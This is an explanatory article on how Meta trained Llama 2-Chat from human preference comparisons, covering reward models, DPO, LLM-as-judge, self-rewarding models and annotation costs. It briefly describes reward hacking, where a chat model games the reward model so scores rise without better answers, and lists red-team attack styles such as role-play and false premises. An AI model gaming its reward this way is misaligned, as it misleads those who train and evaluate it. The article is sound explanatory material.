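# Meta's human-labelled preferences for Llama 2 and its research group's move to self-rewarding models

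## How comparisons train a chat model, and which part of Meta did what

Llama 2-Chat is a family of chat models that Meta released in July 2023. Paid annotators shaped its behaviour largely by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one, which they did more than a million times. In 2024 researchers at Meta and New York University described "self-rewarding" language models, which produced such judgements by scoring their own answers. A successor published that summer also judged its own scoring. The two approaches share most of their techniques, but different parts of Meta developed them.

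### Learning to answer by imitation

A language model first learns to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, engineers run an enormous corpus through the model and adjust its weights, which are billions of numbers, so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with four more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

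Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Training uses the same next-token objective as before, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, the number that training minimizes. Meta started with public instruction data, then set aside millions of third-party examples because many were too poor or too uniform for dialogue. It got notably better results from a much smaller set written by its vendors' annotators, and stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

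Touvron and colleagues stopped partly because they manually compared human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's output on 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often competitive. The sample was small, and the developers were grading their own model. However, their argument for changing the task does not depend on this check. Annotators differ a good deal in how they write, and a model that imitates all of them also learns from the careless answers. Imitation also cannot make the model much better than the best writer in the group.

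Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. Someone who could not write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better, so people can still give useful feedback once the model writes better than they do. Touvron and colleagues also suggest, without presenting a measurement, that annotators probably disagree less when comparing answers than when writing them. Comparisons still contain noise. When three people independently rated the same pairs of answers for helpfulness in Meta's evaluations, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

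### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People can label only a limited number of pairs, but the training that follows needs a rating for every new answer the model produces. A reward model provides these ratings by giving each answer a single number that predicts how much whoever judged the comparisons would like it. Meta built its reward models from copies of the chat model, replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score.

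Nobody tells the reward model what the score of an answer ought to be. It only has to put the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the basic ranking loss expresses this:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The two r's are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. Making the loss small therefore means giving a high probability to the choices the annotators made.

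Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the gap would be −1, σ(−1) about 0.27, and the loss about 1.31. The wrong order also produces a stronger correction, because the adjustment to each score is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.73 for the wrong order and 0.27 for the right one. Once the gap reaches 4, the loss is below 0.02 and the pair has almost no influence on training. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

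Meta took this loss from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once the reward model is trained, the chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta did this in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the model continually as it writes answers and receives scores.

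A reward model is only an imitation of the annotators, and a chat model under pressure to score well will find the places where the imitation fails. This is reward hacking: the measured reward goes up and the answers do not get better. The usual defence is to charge the model for drifting away from where it started. In PPO the quantity to maximize becomes

reward − β × drift

where the drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking.

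### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is complex and can be unstable. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which avoids much of this by training the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates, starts from the same goal as PPO, a high reward minus β times the drift. For any given reward r, the model that does best at this has an exact formula:

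π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives that answer to that prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before this stage of training. The best model shifts the reference model's probabilities toward answers with a high reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute.

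The trick is to read the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

and the ranking loss uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term is identical for both and cancels. Writing π for the model in training, y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss:

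loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

This loss uses only probabilities that can be computed directly from the model and its frozen reference copy. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, but replaces the score with a measure of how much more probable the answer has become since training began.

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its reference copy. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, a difference of 10. (Shifts of this size are ordinary because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens.) With β at 0.1, the term inside σ is 1 and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example, so training still moves the model further from the reference copy. With β at 0.5, the term is 5 and the loss is under 0.01, so the pair has almost no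 further effect on the model.

DPO does not specify where the comparisons come from. In its plain form, it trains the model on a fixed list of pairs, and as the model improves, its answers look less and less like the ones on that list. Iterative DPO addresses this by repeating the training in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new answers, which are paired and used to train it with DPO again. A person or a model still has to judge which of the new answers is better. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the scheme in 2023, used a fixed reward model for this, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues note in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

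### Using a language model as the judge

A model that follows instructions can also be told to grade answers. In this method, called LLM-as-a-judge (large language model as a judge), the prompt contains a question, one or two answers and some criteria, and the model replies with a score or names the better answer. Meta was already using the method for testing in 2023, when it had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose between answers from Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT because Meta's reward model might favour Meta's chat model.

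With the scoring prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, the judge can award up to five points, added one at a time. An answer earns the first point for including some relevant information, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for being useful on the basic elements. The fourth requires a clear, well-organized answer that deals with the question directly and in full, and the fifth requires expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The judge must also justify its total in at most 100 words. Unlike a reward model, it needs no special output layer or separate loss, because the score is part of the text it writes.

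Some judges of this kind favor whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each comparison in both orders or shuffle the order at random. Judges also tend to favor long answers, which, according to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), can make a model's answers longer with every round of training. Such biases distort the results of a test, but they do more damage in training because the model learns them.

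AI feedback consists of comparisons or scores that a model, rather than a person, produces for training. The best-known earlier case is constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic presented in December 2022. A model criticized and revised its own answers using written principles and was then fine-tuned on the revisions. Next, a model guided by such principles, instead of human raters, ranked answers for reinforcement learning.

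### GenAI and FAIR

Meta's older AI group is FAIR, its laboratory for fundamental research. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded it in December 2013 to do open research, as Goldman recounts in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (2025). Meta moved the lab into its virtual- and augmented-reality division in June 2022 but kept its charter, which was to pursue fundamental breakthroughs through "research excellence, open science, and broad collaboration" (Meta, 2022). Some of the lab's work reached Meta's products, but products were not its main purpose.

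Zuckerberg created the GenAI group in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, to get generative AI into Meta's apps faster. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group and reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, while researchers on longer-term questions stayed outside it and kept publishing.

Accounts differ on which group made Llama 2. Goldman credits FAIR. The best evidence for GenAI is the Llama 2 paper itself, which is signed "GenAI, Meta". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, also names the GenAI team. In a November 2025 post, summarized in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025), LeCun said that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first Llama and that GenAI built Llama 2 through 4. Hugo Touvron is the first author of both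 the Llama 1 and Llama 2 papers, which makes the confusion understandable.

The self-rewarding work came from the research side. The first paper lists its authors' employers only as Meta and New York University, but the follow-up, which builds directly on it, lists FAIR, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University. FAIR's methods were research results, which GenAI was under no obligation to use in Llama models. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, a claim Meta would neither confirm nor deny.

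Meta reorganized these groups more than once. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced a change that Kahn describes as a merger of the two groups, while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire* quotes him as saying Meta would bring them "closer together". The quoted wording fits what followed, because FAIR kept its name and was still outside the product structure in May 2025, when Meta split its other AI work into a products team and a unit responsible for Llama, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports. A month later Zuckerberg put all of these teams, including FAIR, under a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025).

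The main publications fall within a single year:

- July 2023: GenAI releases Llama 2-Chat, with a paper that sets out its training on human comparisons.
- January 2024: *Self-Rewarding Language Models* appears. It starts from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and a few thousand human-made examples, and the model then judges its own answers.
- July 2024: *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* appears. It starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model that could already follow instructions, and trains the model's judging as well as its answers.

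## How Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023

After collecting 27,540 human-written answers for Llama 2-Chat, Meta moved its annotation effort to comparing answers. For safety training, Touvron and colleagues switched entirely to RLHF after gathering only a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers, because the model soon wrote safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

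Reinforcement learning turned out to work very well for the time and money it took. Many on the team had started the project preferring written examples, which give a model more to learn from than a single choice between two answers, and had known reinforcement learning mainly for its instability.

### Choosing the annotators

Meta hired annotators through outside vendors and tested them before they could start. A timed 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed at least 90% on its first part to continue. Another test had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. They then graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already judged, and had to agree with the team on more than 26. Finally, they answered at least six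 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff marked the answers by hand.

Anyone whose taste in answers differed much from the Llama team's would probably have failed these agreement tests, so the comparisons record the preferences of people who judged much as Meta's developers did. That is sensible if the aim is consistent labels, but it makes the annotators a poor sample of the public.

Content managers reviewed the annotations. They corrected small mistakes and rejected anything that needed major changes, with feedback on what was wrong. They checked that each annotation was consistent with the conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, used correct grammar and contained no harmful content. These criteria suit written answers, but Touvron and colleagues do not explain how the managers checked a choice between two answers.

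### Making a comparison

For each comparison, the annotator wrote a prompt and received two answers from different variants of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Two answers from the same model at the same temperature can be nearly identical, which makes it hard to choose between them.

The annotator had to pick one answer and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The format had no tie option, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to choose one and could express doubt only through the rating. Touvron and colleagues preferred this simple format to more elaborate schemes mainly because it let them collect the widest variety of prompts.

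Annotators judged each pair of responses for either helpfulness or safety, with separate guidelines for each goal. The two goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might help the person who asked for them but are unsafe. With separate guidelines, annotators did not have to resolve this conflict for every pair.

### Safety labels and the missing fourth case

In safety work, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out a bad answer. The guidelines listed three broad risk categories:

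- illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking
- hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation, discrimination and self-harm
- unqualified advice on medical, financial or legal matters

They also listed styles of attack. An annotator might appeal to authority, build a question on a false premise, misspell words, hide the request in a metaphor, ask the model to play a role, or write in a language other than English. Under the guidelines, a good reply first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks and gave further information if possible. Meta revised the guidelines as it identified new risks.

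Annotators chose the safer answer in each pair and added a safety label, which sorted the pairs into three groups. The chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe in 18% of the safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%.

Fewer than one safety comparison in five set a safe answer against an unsafe one. When both answers were safe, annotators presumably chose the one that handled the subject better; when both were unsafe, they chose the less harmful one. A pair of unsafe answers is still useful because a reward model's scores are only relative.

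In the fourth possible case, the annotator prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues left out all such pairs because they believed people would prefer safer answers anyway. If that were always true, there would be no such pairs to leave out, so the exclusion is better understood as a policy than as a finding about human preferences. The researchers do not report how many pairs they removed, if any.

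Meta also trained on safety data from exercises by its red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and vendors' staff.

### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and every batch was larger than the one before. The total was 1,418,091, and 45% of these came from the last three batches. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to new annotators and to existing annotators getting faster with practice.

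In a Latent Space podcast about the release in July 2023, Nathan Lambert, who helped lead work on human feedback at the AI company Hugging Face, described how such contracts usually run. The vendor starts with small deliveries so that the customer can read samples and change the instructions before the volume grows. Lambert thought the whole process would have taken weeks to months. He also suggested that Llama 2 was weak at programming because vendors had very few annotators who knew much about code, so comparisons of code came in slowly.

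Collecting comparisons in batches also helped keep the reward model accurate as the chat model improved. If an early chat model often ignores half of the question, annotators will reject those answers, and the reward model will learn to penalize omissions. Once the chat model answers in full, the remaining differences are subtler, and the reward model has seen few comparisons that depend on them. Its accuracy can then fall quickly, just as the chat model is being trained to maximize its scores.

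Touvron and colleagues therefore gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning, using answers from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat. They trained five versions this way, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They drew answers from both the previous version and the new one, so they could also test whether the new model was better without extra annotation.

Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move gradually to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. As evidence of this shift, Touvron and colleagues report that a reward model gave lower scores to answers to the later prompts. This is only indirect evidence that the prompts became harder, since it depends on the reward model scoring all the batches fairly.

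The average example, made up of the conversation so far and one answer, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Longer answers seem to account for most of the increase. The average answer grew from 159 tokens to 259, while the average number of turns hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.3), although Touvron and colleagues say they collected more multi-turn conversations on purpose.

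As the chat model improved, annotators found it harder to choose between its answers. Over the batches, the share of pairs they marked as negligibly better or unsure rose sharply, and the share marked as significantly better fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better answers, since two good answers are hard to tell apart. That is plausible, but the prompts were getting harder and new annotators were joining over the same weeks, and either could also have made people less certain. Meta was buying more comparisons each week, and a growing share of them carried little information. On the closest pairs, Meta's own reward models agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance.

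### Comparison with public datasets

Researchers outside the large companies had much less data of this kind. Touvron and colleagues set their collection beside seven open datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta (helpfulness and safety) | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440.2 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371.1 |
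| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 251.5 |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 152.5 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123.3 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237.2 |

The StackExchange dataset is close to Meta's in size, but it consists of single questions and answers from online forums. The two Anthropic datasets are the most similar to Meta's, as the only others with conversations of several turns. Meta's dataset has more than eight times as many comparisons as those two combined, and its examples are over three times as long.

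### How far the raters agreed

Touvron and colleagues reported how much raters agreed in their evaluations, but not in the training comparisons. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was lower for closely matched models, such as Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, than when one model was clearly better.

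For safety, the agreement scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch, with an average of 0.92 on Llama 2-Chat's answers. Because the tasks were different, these scores don't show that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness. Helpfulness raters compared two answers on a seven-point scale, while safety raters graded a single answer on a five-point scale that ran from a severe violation to a safe and very helpful reply. Agreement was also highest for models that rarely broke the rules, where most answers were easy to pass, and lower for Vicuna, an open chat model with many violations.

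The training labels may have been more or less consistent than this. Touvron and colleagues say only that annotators agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different, and give no numbers. They also don't say how many people judged each training pair. In *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023), Lambert thought it was three, but Touvron and colleagues describe three raters only for evaluations.

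### What the comparisons cost

Meta has not published a price. In the same post, Lambert estimated that the comparisons would have cost about $25 million at market rates. On the podcast, he explained that he had taken a pilot contract, under which Hugging Face was buying a small amount of similar data, and scaled it up to Meta's volume.

Lambert soon acknowledged that his estimate was too high. He had priced every comparison as if it were a separate prompt, but a conversation of several turns produces several comparisons. In a correction dated 19 July 2023, he put the error at a factor of two, and the body of the post now gives a figure of $8 million or more. In January 2024, on Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, he called it a factor of four. He said Meta's total might represent only 400,000 prompts, at a cost of $6 million to $8 million "if not more". The following month, he gave a range of $6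 million to $10 million in *Alignment-as-a-service*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects.

In a personal blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, jmamath assumes a much lower price of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, which would put Meta's whole dataset at roughly $425,000 to $950,000. Lambert's later range works out at about $4 to $7 per comparison, and it is more credible because he based it on a real contract for similar work. Meta's annotators had to write a prompt, often within a longer conversation, and read two answers of a couple of hundred words each, which takes longer than the simple labelling that the lowest prices cover.

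The estimate of $6 million to $10 million is extrapolated from one buyer's prices, and Meta may have negotiated lower ones. It also covers only the comparisons Meta reported. Lambert thought the company had probably bought other data and thrown some away.

### What Meta kept private

Touvron and colleagues thank their annotators and name the Meta staff who organized the work. They do not name the vendors, although they found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model. They also do not say how many annotators there were, where they lived, who employed them, on what terms or for how much. The number of annotators must have been large by the end, because the last weekly batch would have kept about 500 people busy full time if each comparison took five minutes.

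Information about the vendors is second-hand. On the July 2023 podcast, Lambert said that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had announced that it took part in the work. One of the hosts noted that Surge's larger rival, Scale AI, had called itself a launch partner in its own announcement but had not claimed to have supplied data. In January 2024, a speaker on the same podcast said that Scale would happily tell people it had supplied all of the data, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete.

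Such silence about data labour was normal in the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Meta came first among the ten developers in the original index of October 2023, with 54 points, according to Tech Policy Press' *Looking Beyond the Black Box*, but transparency about labour was very low across the group. By May 2024 the average score had risen from 37 to 58, but Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers were still opaque about labour.

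Meta released the weights of Llama 2-Chat, but not the comparisons or the reward models it trained on them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how consistent the labels were or what the annotators asked. The data might have been less useful to them than its size suggests, because many of the answers came from early versions of the model that Meta had since replaced. In January 2024, Lambert guessed that other developers would have found 20% to 40% of it "pretty useful".

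## The two reward models and how they trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained two reward models on its comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because an answer can be good by one standard and bad by the other. Touvron and colleagues illustrate this with two answers, which both models scored from 0 to 1. One prompt asked how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up. The answer explained the fraud step by step and scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. Another prompt asked for ways to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The answer was a refusal with some advice about honesty in business, and it scored 0.95 for safety but 0.20 for helpfulness.

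A single reward model would have to learn both which of two answers is better and how to recognize adversarial prompts, which people write to draw out a harmful answer. It would need to recognize them because a refusal is a good reply to the dishonest car dealer but a poor one to someone who wants a recipe. Touvron and colleagues expected the task to be easier for two separate models.

Later research also found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models trained with DPO for safety, helpfulness or both. Across all set-ups, larger gains in one went with smaller gains, or losses, in the other (a linear fit explained 77% of the variation). None of the trained models became both safe and helpful, although the training data included answers from models that were both. The experiment used only four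 starting models, all well behind the state of the art, so it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### The training data

Touvron and colleagues started both reward models as copies of a chat model to give them the same knowledge. They worried that a mismatch could lead a reward model to favour invented facts.

Public datasets got the reward models started while Meta was still collecting its own comparisons. The team kept this data in the mix later because it did no visible harm. They also thought it might help the reward models generalize and make reward hacking harder. After many experiments they settled on a different mix for each model:

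- The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, combined with "equal parts" of data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the open-source datasets. (The wording does not make clear whether the two added sources were equal to each other or together equalled the helpfulness data.)
- The safety model learned from all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which made up 90% of its mix. The other 10% came from Meta's helpfulness comparisons and open-source helpfulness data.

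Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety reward model's training mix, and it especially helped the model judge pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because the choice between them then depended on quality.

Meta trained each model for only one pass through its data. In earlier experiments, longer training had led to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

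### A margin for clear preferences

The basic ranking loss treats all comparisons alike, but Meta's annotators had also rated how much better the chosen answer was. Touvron and colleagues used these ratings in the helpfulness model by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins. The small set was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". The large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0.

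Suppose an annotator marked the chosen answer as significantly better, and the reward model scores it 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The gap is 1, and the margin changes the loss as follows:

| Margin | Value inside σ | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Without a margin, the loss is already low, at 0.31. With a margin of 3, the same scores produce a loss almost seven times as large, and the gap between them has to grow to 4 before the loss falls back to 0.31. The model therefore learns to score answers further apart when the annotator saw a big difference between them.

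The margin improved accuracy only slightly. On helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", accuracy rose from 79.1% with no margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin reduced accuracy on the closest pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, which could cause problems during reinforcement learning because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

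Other researchers have since looked for better ways to use the ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) points out that a margin can produce a high loss on a pair the model already ranks correctly, as in the last row of the table, which may push the model away from a correct prediction. It instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted this method because it had worked better than the margin. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes both methods as arbitrary because neither is based on a model of how people choose a rating.

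*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a more favourable result, in which adding a margin to all the data improved the reward model. That margin came from a calculated measure of preference strength instead of the annotators' ratings. Meta dropped the margin term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

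### Teaching the safety model where unsafe begins

A ranking loss trains a model to rank answers, but not to identify which ones are acceptable. Meta needed safety scores with a fixed meaning because it planned to treat answers below a certain score as unsafe.

It therefore gave the safety model an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The term presumably used the annotators' safety labels, but Touvron and colleagues do not give its formula. To test its effect, they counted any answer that scored below 0.5 as unsafe. The safety model caught 73.0% of the unsafe answers in the test set without the term and 90.4% with it.

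That is a large gain, but the comparison does not include how many safe answers wrongly fell below the threshold. A model that gave everything lower scores would also catch more unsafe answers. Ranking accuracy also improved slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%, so the extra term did not make the model worse at its main task.

### How accurate the reward models were

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. A reward model was correct if it gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures below are percentages.

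| Test comparisons | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

The overall figures are low because many of the pairs were close. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This seems reasonable, since mistaking a very bad answer for a good one does more damage than confusing two similar answers. The safety model did very well on the clear pairs in its own test set. The helpfulness model did worse on those in its own set, ranking almost one in five differently from the annotator.

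These results only partly support the decision to train two models. The safety model did poorly on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model, which was also trained on safety comparisons, came within two percentage points of the safety model on safety. The table doesn't include a single model trained for both tasks, so it doesn't show how much Meta gained by separating them. The safety model also had to produce a score that could serve as a threshold, though, in addition to ranking responses.

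Both models did better on most of the public datasets than on Meta's own comparisons. The helpfulness model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's Helpful dataset and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset. One likely reason is that the responses in Meta's pairs came from successively better versions of one chat model and were harder to tell apart.

Meta also tested GPT-4 as a judge by showing it both answers and asking it to choose the better one. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of the safety comparisons. Even without training specifically for this task, it did better than the two publicly available reward models in the test, SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant. The better of those two reached 53.8% on helpfulness and 53.4% on safety.

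Meta's reward models had an advantage over GPT-4 because they had learned from comparisons collected under the same guidelines as the test set. GPT-4 received a one-line question that did not describe those guidelines. A more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Touvron and colleagues do not report trying one.

Larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. Accuracy had not levelled off when Meta stopped collecting comparisons, so more of them would probably have improved the reward models further. Touvron and colleagues expected any such improvement to carry over directly to Llama 2-Chat, all else being equal.

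They also checked whether a score was meaningful without a second answer for comparison. Three annotators graded individual answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores generally rose with the grades. The check mattered because the next stage of training would score answers one at a time.

### Combining the two scores

Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer, so Meta had to combine the models. It did not average their scores. Its rule chose one of them for each answer:

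- The reward is the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Applied to the two examples at the start of this section, the rule gives very different rewards depending on the tag:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if tagged | Reward if not tagged |
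|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explanation of a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refusal to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Training would discourage the Ponzi answer if the prompt were tagged, even though much of the answer could appear in an encyclopedia. If the prompt were untagged, the answer would be among the most highly rewarded, because its score of 0.21 is above the 0.15 threshold. If the car prompt were untagged, training would discourage a refusal that Meta wanted.

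The threshold gives some protection when a prompt has no tag. If the model gave the car dealer a detailed list of tricks and the safety model scored the list 0.05, the reward would be 0.05, lower than the 0.20 for refusing. But a milder list with a safety score of 0.16 would be judged only on helpfulness and might get a very high reward.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta relied on the tags for the rest.

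Before using the combined reward, Meta reversed the logistic function that had squeezed the scores into the range 0 to 1, which turns 0.98 into about 3.9 and 0.21 into about −1.3. It then "whitened" the results, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Touvron and colleagues found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty for drifting from the original model.

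Under this rule, helpfulness has no direct effect on the reward for a tagged prompt. A curt refusal and a thoughtful one get different rewards only if their safety scores differ, although the safety model had learned something about quality from its helpfulness data and from pairs of safe answers. In a later OpenAI design, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an answer to a safety-related prompt gets a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful, and a truly unsafe answer gets none. If a full answer would be unsafe, the model can still get a good reward by offering a safe alternative.

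Safe RLHF also learns helpfulness and harm separately, but it trains the model to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a set level (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). Later work gives some support to choosing the reward by type of prompt, as Meta did. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate reward for harmless ones gave a better balance between safety and refusals than one preference reward for all prompts.

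### Rejection sampling and PPO

Meta used only rejection sampling up to RLHF-V4, and then added PPO after rejection sampling for the fifth and last version.

In each round of rejection sampling, the latest model generated answers and the best reward model then available scored them. Sampling more answers raises the best score but not the typical one. The gap between these scores is roughly what the model can gain by learning from the best answer.

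This works only if the answers differ, so temperature matters. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3. Touvron and colleagues had to adjust it during training because RLHF changed how much variety the model produced at a given temperature. Later versions tended to give the same answer to a factual question even at higher temperatures, but their answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, stayed varied.

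Meta used rejection sampling only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers selected from the large one. This passed some of the large model's abilities on to them.

At first, each version learned only from answers written by the version before it. RLHF-V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at some things, including writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures.

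PPO draws only one answer per prompt, updates the model, and then draws the next answers from the updated model. Meta used 512 answers in each round. PPO also uses a clipping threshold, which Meta set at 0.2, to limit the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update.

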